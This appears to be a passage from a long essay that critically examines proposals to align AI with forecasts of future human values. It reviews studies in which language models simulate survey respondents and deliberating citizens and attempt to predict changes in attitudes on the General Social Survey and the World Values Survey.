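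He starts from real weaknesses in the alternatives. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers captures their current preferences, including confused and short-sighted ones. A list of principles raises the question of who should write it. Philosophers have proposed following what fully rational and informed people would want, but nobody knows how to compute that. Forecasts have the advantage that later surveys can show they were wrong.

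Ghenis expects people's values to differ. In his illustration, 30% of people put individual liberty first, 25% collective welfare and 20% the environment, while the rest have spiritual or other priorities. An AI aligned with this distribution would prefer actions that many groups could accept, and would avoid any that catastrophically violated the values of any sizeable group. He would not simply ask people, because their answers vary with framing and mood, a survey of Americans in 1990 would not have revealed their views on same-sex marriage in 2020, and proper deliberation is too slow and expensive for most decisions.

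Another argument supports his side. A developer who uses the values of 2026 has also chosen a date. A system built in 1950 and trained on the opinions of the time would have applied that decade's views of women and racial minorities for as long as people used it.

The weak point is the step from predicting what people will value to deciding what an AI should do. A forecaster in 1928 who correctly predicted how many Germans would support or tolerate the persecution of Jews in 1938 would have had reason to resist that change and no reason to adopt those values early. Values can spread because they help a group win wars or raise many children, whether or not they are wise. One research question in *Predicting what future people value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is whether some values will be selected for in this way.

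Such drift is also a good reason to forecast values. If a society is gradually coming to care less about cruelty, people who object would want to know while they can still do something about it. A forecast can serve as that warning without any moral authority, as long as it is accurate.

Harman's paper helps explain when a future view might have authority. If you reasonably expect to believe something tomorrow, and will be no worse informed then, it is plausible that you should believe it now. She argues that the same principle fails for desires, because what people can reasonably want changes with their attachments. A forecast that people in 2075 will condemn a pesticide because researchers have found it causes cancer would be a reason to act today, but a forecast that they will love wide roads because they grew up beside them would not. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise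 of Caring*, Shemmer likewise holds that a person's future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

This is why reflection matters so much to Ghenis's proposal. Values people reached by learning more and thinking harder would have a stronger claim than the results of a 2075 poll. But the surveys he relies on record what people told an interviewer, usually without much reflection, and extending the trend predicts more of the same kind of answer. He accepts as a "fair critique" that defining reflection may bring in the researcher's own values.

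His proposal also has the problem of the two towns. If widely used AI systems acted on a forecast that people would come to put liberty first, they might encourage people to do so. A forecast that people would put collective welfare first might have come true in the same way, and the people of either future could approve of the result.

Ghenis has since narrowed his claim. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), a February preprint, reports tests in which models predicted some trends but missed a reversal. In it, he distinguishes predicting values from prescribing them. He writes that conflating the two would be paternalistic, because it would use predicted preferences to override the democratic choices of people alive now. He now presents forecasts as one input to democratic deliberation, alongside current preferences and philosophical argument. This position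 is much more defensible, though it gives up the most ambitious part of the original plan.

### Circumstances instead of dates

The preprint also recommends attaching forecasts to circumstances. Researchers would ask what people would value given material abundance, good information and time to deliberate, instead of what people will value in 2050. This would help the council, which could ask about residents "if the town removes cars" and residents "if it builds for them", making the dependence on today's choice visible in the question. Simulating a panel dated only "2075" requires assuming one plan or the other, and that assumption may go unstated.

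However, forecasts of this kind are hard to check. Pollsters will be able to survey people in 2050, but a society with universal abundance and calm deliberation may never exist. Ghenis also lists the absence of political manipulation as a possible condition, and a forecaster could blame almost any failed forecast on manipulation. As a partial substitute for a test, Ghenis compares the values of richer and poorer Americans today. He acknowledges that education and other factors may explain the differences. Another problem is that today's rich are richer than their neighbours, which could not be true of everyone in an age of abundance.

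Somebody must also choose the circumstances that the forecast assumes. Ghenis points out that a forecast assuming abundance and democratic deliberation will yield different values from one assuming lasting inequality and polarised media, and he calls the choice inherently political. Stating the conditions is better than giving only a date, because other people can then dispute them, but it does not show which future should guide present decisions.

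### Speaking for people who do not exist

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about human representatives. In *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Zwarthoed (2018) asks how anyone could represent people who do not exist yet. The question is practical, since a review co-written by Iñigo González-Ricoy lists attempts at such representation in Israel, the Philippines, Wales, Finland and Chile.

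Michael Rose, a researcher at Leuphana University in Germany, doubts that the non-identity problem matters here. He thinks the relevant fact is that future people will be citizens of a certain country with equal political rights, whoever they turn out to be. This is a good reply to the worry about who will be born, because a representative can defend a future citizen's right to clean water without knowing who that citizen will be. It helps less in deciding what the representative should say about cars, because the residents of both towns would be equal citizens with opposite wishes.

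Another approach is to ask whom future people would accept as their representatives. *Who should represent future generations in climate planning?* (2022) proposes criteria for selecting representatives who could win the "hypothetical acceptance" of future generations. The two towns complicate this test as well, since the motorists in one and the car-free residents of the other might accept different people.

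Accountability is harder still, because future generations cannot appoint their representatives or hold them to account, as González-Ricoy notes. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), he reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that representatives may further their own agenda, since future people can't contradict them. He considers some of these difficulties serious but none intractable. Simulated people make Karnein's worry more pressing, because an official can rewrite a prompt until the nurse of 2075 supports the official's plan, and then present the opinion as hers. Living voters can at least identify a human representative, and may be able to remove them.

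A government can fail future people by misjudging their interests or by forgetting about them. A simulated citizen might help officials remember future people even if her opinions were wrong, as long as the officials treated her as a reminder and did not count her vote. Some critics of representation would rather protect future interests by constraining present governments. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson, 2010) uses the term "democratic trusteeship", and a trustee can look after property without claiming to know what the heirs will like. A council acting as a trustee might remove the cars but keep the old road corridor free of buildings, so that the residents of 2075 could bring the cars back.

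## How simulated people compare with living ones

Researchers can ask a model to answer a survey as people who are alive now, then compare its answers with theirs. Research since 2023 shows that models often do not reflect the present well. This contradicts an assumption made by critics who say that a simulation only reflects the present, since they take for granted that it at least does so accurately.

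### The first comparisons

In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the profiles of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had the model answer for them. According to *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated voters had a 39.1% chance of choosing Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model given suitable profiles could reproduce the opinions of many distinct groups. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' opinions with Pew Research Center surveys and found a good match for some groups of Americans and a poor one for others.

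Bisbee and colleagues (2024) simulated respondents to the same election survey and found every simulated average within one standard deviation of the human one. That margin is generous, because the standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average and can be three points on a ten-point scale. The simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than the real ones did, and an analyst relating their answers to demographic traits would often have drawn different conclusions than from the real respondents. Citing work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report in *Probable but Not Valid* that models' answers also depend strongly on the order and labels of the options.

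### Close averages and missing variety

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, using data from 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They wrote a profile of each person from 14 facts such as age, religion and job. They then generated 30 simulated versions of each person, once by asking the questions in separate sessions and once by submitting the whole questionnaire at once. The 27 questions were about the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are ever justifiable.

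The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. But the simulated answers varied much less, with a standard deviation that was on average only 23 to 24% of the real figure. On eight questions, all 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer. For example, they all agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living, while the real average was about midway between "hard to say" and "agree".

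Some of the variety in the real survey may be due to carelessness, since a few people who said that terrorism can be justified may have misread the scale. But carelessness can hardly explain the result for the death penalty, an old and familiar dispute, where the standard deviation fell from 2.99 in the survey to about 0.7 in the simulation. The simulation did best on homosexuality, keeping about two-thirds of the real spread. Lam and colleagues think the model identified this as the one active moral dispute in Singapore.

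Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found a similar loss in South Korea. They gave six models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and compared the personas' choices on eight policy questions with national surveys. One question was whether the government should first promote flexible work for parents or raise the cap on parental-leave pay. In the survey, 61% preferred flexible work, but practically all the personas did when run on GPT-6-sol, the study's main model. Across the eight questions, that model's results differed from the surveys by an average of 31 percentage points, and the other five models' averages were between 23 and 31 points.

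The personas also misrepresented which groups held which views. Where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, wrong in 51 and tied in ten. When it received an original questionnaire with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

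Simulated people can be out of date. Ma and colleagues had three models answer as 9,249 Americans from 2012 when asked what kinds of music they liked. The simulated people liked too many kinds, and their tastes followed social class in ways that no longer held among real Americans. The models may have learned these patterns from decades of older writing about taste. If so, a persona from 2075 might express some opinions that were already old-fashioned in 2026.

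### Percentages instead of people

The best results come from asking a model to estimate a group's answers directly, without simulating individuals. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option.

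The estimated percentages were closer to the real distribution than the role-played answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The largest gain was in variety. The role-played answers were often identical all twenty times, because the model tended to return the most probable answer each time. Their standard deviation was about ten times as far from the human figure as the standard deviation of the estimated percentages, which were slightly too varied. Role-play did better in some cases where the real group was almost unanimous. The estimated percentages still missed a group's average opinion by about 15% of the response range, and they were less accurate for conservatives.

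The result suggests that a council interested in how opinion divides should ask a model for percentages instead of having it simulate individuals such as the nurse from Rotterdam. That would also make it clear that the output is a machine's forecast.

But models can get percentages badly wrong too. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined models' daily predictions, during the 2024 American presidential campaign, of the share of voters who would view each candidate favourably in exit polls. It compared nine configurations with five polls by established organisations. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models predicted well above 80%. For Donald Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points and went in both directions. Giving a model web search did not reliably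 help, even though the polls were public.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because they predicted the answers of voters after the election, while some of the polls covered all adults months earlier. This difference is unlikely to account for errors of 30 points. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of text about Trump as a politician and much less about Harris, who entered the race only months before the election. If the amount of text matters this much, the prospects for simulating people in 2075 are poor, since nobody has written anything from their point of view.

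### Newer models and fuller profiles

Many of these models are old by the standards of October 2026, and newer releases might make smaller errors. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, which had 68 questions about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. They had 47 language models answer as 100 of these people and scored each set of answers from 0 to 1. The score combined how often each answer was given, which answers tended to go together, and several other properties that matter to psychologists.

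The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents by imitating patterns in real data, scored 0.824 after Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to the other 163 employees. The difference is within the margin of error, which is a success for the language model because it had no answers from the survey to imitate. Measured against only the 100 people being simulated, MiniMax M3 scored higher than a second group of 100 real employees did on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the score cannot distinguish the best models from real people in samples of this size.

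Newer models did not reliably score higher. In five of the ten product lines compared, the latest version scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score higher by that much in any of them. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models tested, came last with 0.510. The survey was about working life, so the ranking might not hold for moral or political questions.

They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale and write no text. Averaged over everyone, these probabilities came much closer to the real frequencies than single answers did, much as Gong and colleagues found with percentages. But they predicted a particular person's answer less well than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

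This is partly because a profile reveals little. Even a statistical model trained on real employees' answers, along with their age, education, position and other profile details, predicted answers only 1% better than the overall frequencies did. Jang and colleagues found something similar when they removed information from their personas. The average error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts and 31 with a full life story. The details that make a simulated citizen seem real, such as her job and city, may therefore add almost nothing to the accuracy of her opinions.

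### Possible effects of post-training

Post-training could account for several of these errors. Training an assistant to be agreeable might make its personas like too many kinds of music, and training it to avoid endorsing harm might keep any of them from rating theft as even slightly justifiable. In the Singapore study, the simulated respondents were more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than the real ones, and more favourable to immigration on several questions. These differences could come from developers' choices, or from training text that mostly reflects other countries.

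Parikh and colleagues suggest that safety training may have pushed election predictions towards whatever seemed socially acceptable, but they did not test this. Some models refused to predict at all, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. Measuring the effect requires asking the same questions of versions of a model with and without such training. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpenAI models and found that training on human feedback shifted the opinions the models expressed. The 2026 studies described here did not make this comparison, so it remains unclear how much post-training changes the opinions of the people a current model simulates.

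### The Shin-Kori simulation

People who want to consult simulated people are often looking for considered judgements, which a questionnaire does not provide. Ghenis, for example, hoped to predict what humanity would value after long reflection. Researchers can easily have simulated citizens discuss a question for several rounds and then report their conclusions. Jang and colleagues investigated whether such citizens change their minds because of one another.

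The first discussions were among the fictional Koreans. Six agents, three on each side of a policy question, took turns speaking for three rounds, and each could read everything said so far. After every round, the agents privately chose a side. The discussions looked good because agents replied to each other more as the rounds went on, they nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and between 35 and 50% of them changed sides.

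Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents in what they call a sealed monologue, where each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The groups ended with nearly the same split as before. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent out of six. Other agents had some influence in individual groups, mainly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start. But a group's initial opinions had little effect on its final split. On six of the seven questions with enough personas on both sides, groups ended with similar splits whether they began unanimously for a policy, unanimously against it or evenly divided.

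Among agents running on GPT-6-sol, adding one sentence to the first-round prompt that reminded them which side they were on cut the share who changed sides from about half to 1% or less. The groups that got the reminder scored at least as well as the others on most measures of discussion quality, so a respectful and well-argued transcript does not show that anybody was persuaded. Two other language models did the scoring, and two human readers agreed only loosely with them and with each other.

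Jang and colleagues compared simulated deliberation with a 2017 public consultation on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The consultation was a deliberative poll, in which the organisers surveyed a panel of citizens before giving them any information, again after presentations and study materials, and once more after a three-day meeting. Jang and colleagues used records from the first survey to build 498 agents with the age, sex, province, occupation and party preference of real respondents. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

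| | At first | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

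The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Information raised support slightly among the real citizens and lowered it in five of the six models. Discussion and monologue again gave similar results, at most nine points apart.

The models' one success here was in ranking groups by their level of support. Where support among real respondents differed by more than five points between two groups, such as supporters of different parties, the agents ranked them correctly in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. This is far better than on the eight policy questions, perhaps because these profiles included party preference.

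Although the figures for the real panel were stable, many of its members changed position. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% by the end, so about a third of the citizens made up their minds. Others may have switched sides in both directions, but the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

Jang and colleagues also showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label. On GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents changed sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, agents changed sides less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Members of a real assembly meet partly to learn from one another, so a meeting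 of such agents fails to serve much of the purpose of deliberation.

When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, without a persona, all six correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. Yet the citizens they simulated decided the opposite. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model's results more than two points closer to the real panel's.

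The simulation included much less than the real meeting, which had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions. The agents read only two one-paragraph summaries. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and stronger models might respond to each other more. Still, anyone who presents the conclusions of simulated citizens from 2075 as the product of reflection could also run the sealed monologue, because if it gives the same conclusions, the discussion did not produce them.

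Jang and colleagues see more promise in using such debates to collect arguments for people to consider. Most agents gave reasons for both sides by the end. The surveys recorded only opinions, so it is unknown whether real citizens would give the same reasons.

### Minority views as early signs of change

The loss of variety could matter more for the future than for the present. Majority views often begin as minority views, as opposition to slavery did, so a simulation that leaves out minority views may also leave out the first signs of change.

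Suppose support for giving legal rights to rivers rises steadily from 5% to 60% over forty years. If every persona gives its group's most common answer, and the groups are much alike, the simulated figure will stay near 0% for most of that time, then jump to nearly 100% when real support passes one half. Real simulations are less extreme, but the Korean personas came close when they reduced a minority of 39% to almost nothing. The Singapore result suggests the same problem. If a model shows disagreement mainly on disputes that are already famous, it will tend to miss those that are just beginning.

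None of the studies described here tests this inference. They all compare a simulation with opinion at about the same date, and none checks whether the minority views it lost later spread. A test would need old surveys on questions where opinion later changed, and would have to check whether simulations that kept more of the minority views gave better warning of the change. They might not, because most minority views never become popular, so a simulation that kept them all would give many false alarms. Asking for percentages might also avoid the loss of minority views, since the estimates that Gong and colleagues obtained had slightly too much variety.

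### Why a match today is not a forecast

Even if a simulation reproduced every current survey perfectly, that would be no evidence that it could predict future answers. A printed copy of the surveys would match them just as well, but using it as a guide to 2075 would mean assuming that people's answers won't change.

Leakage of survey results into a model's training data can also make simulated people match living ones more closely than they otherwise would. The survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, seven months before their model's training cutoff, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned from documents that summarised the results. A model simulating people in 2075 can't learn from such documents, because none exist yet.

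Suppose 70% of people under 40 approve of assisted dying today, but only 40% of people over 60 do. If the young keep their opinion for life, approval will rise as they replace the old. If people become more cautious as they age, overall approval will hardly change. A simulated 70-year-old in 2075 was born in 2005 and is 21 in 2026. The model can give her the opinion of today's young people, as if she had kept it, or that of today's 70-year-olds, as if she had changed with age. Both choices fit the current figures exactly, so comparing the model with current surveys can't show which is right.

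A model's failure to match present opinion tells us more about its foresight than success would, but it isn't conclusive. A model could overstate a candidate's popularity by 15 points all year and still report correctly that it was rising. The election predictions show little sign of this skill. GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the period, and many models repeated their figure for Harris for days before changing it. A direct test of foresight has to score models on how well they predict changes in opinion from one survey to a later one.

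## Tests of whether models can forecast changes in values

A holdout test scores a forecast against results the forecaster could not have seen. To test a model on values, a researcher can choose a survey question whose wording has stayed the same for decades, give the model the results up to a certain year and have it predict the result for a later year. The test is invalid if the later result was in the model's training data. A change in the survey's methods can also mislead, because it may shift the figures even if opinions have not changed.

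The usual score is the mean absolute error. For *n* questions, where *y* is the survey's result and *ŷ* the forecast,

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*y* − *ŷ*|.

If a model forecasts 50% and 70% on two survey questions and the results are 54% and 60%, it misses by 4 and 10 points, so its mean absolute error is 7 points. That error would be impressive if opinion on the two questions had moved by 20 points on average since the last survey, but if it had moved by only 3, a no-change forecast, which repeats the old results, would have been more accurate.

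### Sixteen American attitudes

In his February 2026 preprint, Ghenis tested models as forecasters of values using the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972. He calculated the share of Americans giving the more liberal answer to each question, gave the models those percentages year by year, and asked for a single number for a later year. He did not ask the models to play a citizen of 2024, so the results show what a model can predict but are little evidence of how well a simulated person would express it.

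In the larger test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received data up to 2010 and predicted 16 attitudes for 2024. Its mean absolute error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the no-change forecast. The table gives Ghenis's percentages. The two columns of changes are not in the preprint and come from subtracting his 2010 figures from the others.

| Attitude | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Survey in 2024 | Predicted change | Real change |
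|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the ban on school prayer | 44 | 46 | 46 | +2 | +2 |
| Rejects the view that women are unsuited to politics | 79 | 81 | 82 | +2 | +3 |
| Too little spending on education | 72 | 75 | 76 | +3 | +4 |
| Favours gun permits | 74 | 72 | 70 | −2 | −4 |
| Calls themselves liberal | 29 | 31 | 29 | +2 | 0 |
| Too little spending on the environment | 57 | 60 | 66 | +3 | +9 |
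| Too little spending on health | 60 | 80 | 74 | +20 | +14 |
| Other people can be trusted | 33 | 31 | 25 | −2 | −8 |
| Other people try to be fair | 38 | 40 | 46 | +2 | +8 |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48 | 60 | 68 | +12 | +20 |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 53 | 56 | 65 | +3 | +12 |
| Government should reduce inequality | 42 | 45 | 54 | +3 | +12 |
| Government should help the poor | 28 | 30 | 39 | +2 | +11 |
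| Opposes the death penalty | 32 | 30 | 40 | −2 | +8 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 | +2 | +16 |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34 | 37 | 51 | +3 | +17 |

Fourteen of the 16 forecasts differed from the 2010 figure by only 2 or 3 points. The survey has averaged a little over 2,000 respondents a wave, which gives a margin of error of about two points, so most of the predicted changes were hardly larger than that margin. On average, the model predicted a change of about 4 points, and the real change was about 9. The two forecasts of larger changes, on health spending and marijuana, account for 44% of the model's advantage over a forecast of no change.

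A much cruder rule does fairly well on the same data. Adding 3 points to every 2010 figure, whatever the question, gives a mean error of 7.5 and the right direction for 13 attitudes, because most American opinion on this list became more liberal. Adding 6 points reduces the error to 6.6, almost the same as the model's, though nobody in 2010 had a particular reason to choose 6. According to the preprint's text, the model got the direction right in 15 cases, but the table marks two as wrong. One of those is self-described liberals, where the real figure did not change, so no direction was right. The model therefore did slightly more than predict modest liberalisation on every question. For instance, it correctly predicted a fall in trust, which the crude rule gets wrong.

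The fourteen-year forecast was also partly hindsight, since the model's training data ran to September 2021 and could have covered eleven of the fourteen years. Oddly, its predictions reflected little of this information. The survey found in 2018 that 56% of Americans thought the country spent too little on racial issues, but the model predicted 37% for 2024. It also predicted 56% acceptance of premarital sex, although the 2018 figure was 62%. Either the model had not learned these results or the instruction to reason from 2010 kept it from using them. Leakage may still have helped with marijuana, since legalisation had become a familiar news story by 2021.

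Ghenis refers to 16 variables, but his preprint lists 17. The results for 2010 to 2024 omit one of these, acceptance of same-sex relations. He acknowledges that every attitude he tested had changed somewhat in the past. This may make the models look better than they are, because a forecaster who always predicts change would do worse on questions where opinion stays the same.

### A trend that turned round

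Ghenis ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Its training cutoff was October 2023, before NORC's interviewers began collecting the 2024 answers in April of that year. The prompt told the model it was a social scientist in 2021 and listed the percentage of Americans who said same-sex relations were not wrong at all: 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the survey found 54.7%.

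GPT-4o's forecast was off by 14.3 points, while a no-change forecast from 2021 would have been off by about 7. GPT-4o even predicted a larger rise than the trend in the prompt suggested. Acceptance had risen by 5 points in the previous three years, and it predicted a rise of 7 in the next three. On marijuana, it predicted 73%, and the survey found 68.5%.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o failed in different ways. GPT-3.5 mostly stayed close to the last figure it had, so it underestimated large changes that had been under way for years. GPT-4o continued a trend past the point where the trend reversed. GPT-3.5's failure fits the criticism that a simulation only reflects the present. GPT-4o did predict a different future, but it took the direction of change from the past.

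Correcting one failure can make the other worse. GPT-3.5 tended to predict changes that were too small, but doubling them all would barely alter its mean error, from 6.4 to 6.5 points, because the forecast for health spending would then overshoot by 26. Doubling GPT-4o's predicted rise in acceptance of same-sex relations would increase its error from 14 to 21 points. To predict larger changes only where they are warranted, a model would have to distinguish trends that are about to speed up from those that are about to reverse.

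The reversal may be partly due to a change in survey method. According to Ghenis, the survey used face-to-face interviews until 2020, mixed several methods in 2021, and has mainly used web questionnaires since 2022. People may answer a sensitive question more candidly on a screen than to an interviewer. But his figures show acceptance falling from 61% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, and he lists both years under the same method, so most of the fall came after the switch.

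He suggests that the fall is probably a short-term fluctuation in a polarised election year, and points out that acceptance is still far above its 1973 level. That may be right, but he arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and he had not preregistered the study. Acceptance also fell in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 29, it fell from 79% to 69%, which is hard to reconcile with any model in which young people keep their tolerance as they age. Other attitudes moved differently over the same three years, which a model that treated liberalisation as a single trend would have missed. Support for abortion for any reason continued to rise, from 56% to 60%, while support for more spending on racial issues slipped from 52% to 51%.

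### How large was the gain?

Ghenis's writings give different figures for how far models beat simpler methods. The results for GPT-3.5 amount to an improvement of 1.44 times over predicting no change. Elsewhere he gives 2.2 times, which comes from results in his online book, *Society in Silico*. With data to 2021, GPT-4o predicted 17 attitudes for 2024 with a mean error of 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for a straight line through the past results and 10.6 for the average of all past surveys. Dividing 10.6 by 4.8 gives the figure of 2.2.

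The historical mean is a very weak baseline for opinions that have moved in one direction for fifty years. For same-sex relations, the six percentages in GPT-4o's prompt average 36%, but the latest was 62%. Compared with the straight line, the gain falls to 1.5 times.

The most informative comparison for this test is again with the no-change forecast, which the book's table of results omits. The preprint gives the 2021 and 2024 figures for six of the 17 attitudes: same-sex relations, premarital sex, spending on racial issues, abortion, gun permits and the death penalty. Repeating the 2021 figures would have missed by 7, 1, 1, 4, 3 and 4 points respectively, a mean of 3.3. GPT-4o's mean error of 4.8 points covers all 17 attitudes, so the two means are not strictly comparable, but they still make it doubtful that GPT-4o beat the no-change forecast over those three years.

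The book and the preprint also give different survey figures for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2022. The book gives 72%, which makes the fall to 55% a drop of 17 points, while the preprint gives 61%. The preprint's figure fits better with the 62% it reports for 2021. Anyone relying on the size of the reversal can calculate it from NORC's public data file. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are several generations behind those of October 2026, and newer ones might avoid some of the errors.

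### Overconfident intervals

A wrong forecast can still be useful if its stated uncertainty is accurate. GPT-4o predicted 69% acceptance of same-sex relations and gave a range of 66 to 72%, which was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the survey result. For marijuana, its range was 70 to 76%. Both results fell outside these ranges. In Ghenis's tests, 90% intervals contained the real figure only about 40 to 50% of the time, and the intervals from ordinary statistical methods were no better.

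He then widened the ranges by 21%, using a correction borrowed from weather forecasting. According to the book, the 80% intervals then had proper coverage. But he chose the size of the correction by looking at the 2024 results, so good coverage that year was to be expected, and it would take a later survey to test whether the correction works.

Ghenis's forecasts for later years look stranger. In the book, the 80% interval for acceptance of same-sex relations narrows from 26 points in 2030 to 22 points in 2100, although the more distant year should be harder to predict. In the preprint, the upper end of the interval for legalising marijuana in 2050 is 103% of the population. The preprint's interval for same-sex relations in 2030 starts at 57%, above the 55% the survey recorded in 2024. Ghenis describes the forecasts as registered predictions that future surveys can test, and advises against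 relying on them.

### What 2026 models know about past change

No survey of values that postdates the newest models has yet provided a fair test of them. A model trained into 2026 may have been trained on the results of the 2024 General Social Survey, so a fair test needs a later wave. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses models to fill in missing survey answers, includes a German election study from early 2025 because the interviews took place after the June 2024 cutoff of one of its models. Its other model could have been trained on the German data, which came out a month before that model's release in July 2025. The paper adds that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports.

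In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked an easier question of four much newer models, whether they could describe changes that had already happened. The four were Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used World Values Survey data from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023, and reduced ten of the survey's indicators to a position on a map with two axes, so that a change in a country's values appears as movement across the map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance, equality and self-expression.

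When the prompt named only a country, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position, with an average error of 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. But the placements were often out of date. Daryani and colleagues found that the survey wave that best matched a model's answer for a country was, on average, between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one.

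They then named both the country and the year. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only part of the movement, with medians ranging from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. In four countries where values had barely changed, all the models showed more movement than the survey did. One would expect both results if the models gave many countries a similar, moderate drift.

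Most countries had drifted towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could get the general direction right without any information about a particular country. Daryani and colleagues checked for this with a shuffling test, which compared each step in a model's account with the real change over the same years, then with the real change in a different period. If the account reflected when a country had changed, it should match the real changes better in their correct order. Only Gemini passed every version of the test, and Qwen's accounts showed no sign of reflecting the timing.

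Six countries had reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Four models were tested on each country, and they reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 cases. Claude's forecast for Zimbabwe turned sharply at the right time, in 2012, but moved only 19% as far as the country had.

Both failures in Ghenis's tests therefore appear again in models from 2026, this time when they are asked about the past, even though the relevant surveys and much commentary were published before training ended. This casts doubt on simulated citizens of 2075, whose prompts also consist largely of a place and a date. The models might still be able to forecast if asked differently. Daryani and colleagues caution that a model may contain information about past change that a simple date in the prompt does not bring out. A forecaster given the earlier survey results, as in Ghenis's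 design, would not need to remember them.

### Training a model on change itself

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on simple prompting by training models on how answers change between surveys. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income, and took each group's most common answer to each question. The models learned from successive waves and predicted answers for 2017 in the United States and 2018 in China. A second version also received information about major events between waves, chosen because they seemed relevant to the values in the question.

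Pi and colleagues report improvements over their baseline of up to 31% on questions the models had trained on and up to 34% on new ones, which suggests that models can learn something from earlier changes in opinion. They also found that American groups were more volatile than Chinese ones, and that younger groups were more sensitive to outside changes than older ones.

However, it was not a real forecast. The target years came long before the paper, so the underlying models' training data may have included the results or text about them. The version that used events was also given American news from 2012 to 2016 to predict 2017, and nobody in 2011 could have had that news. To predict 2075 in the same way, a researcher would need a list of the main events of the next 49 years. The scoring also makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. A group in which support falls from 80% to 55% counts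 as unchanged, because its most common answer is the same.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) lists studies that follow people over many years as one of three areas where even the best models are not accurate enough to transform social science. The paper's data include an American survey that interviewed its participants in six waves between 1986 and 2019. Such data could help distinguish people changing their minds from one generation replacing another, which a series of percentages cannot do.

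### Success in forecasting tournaments

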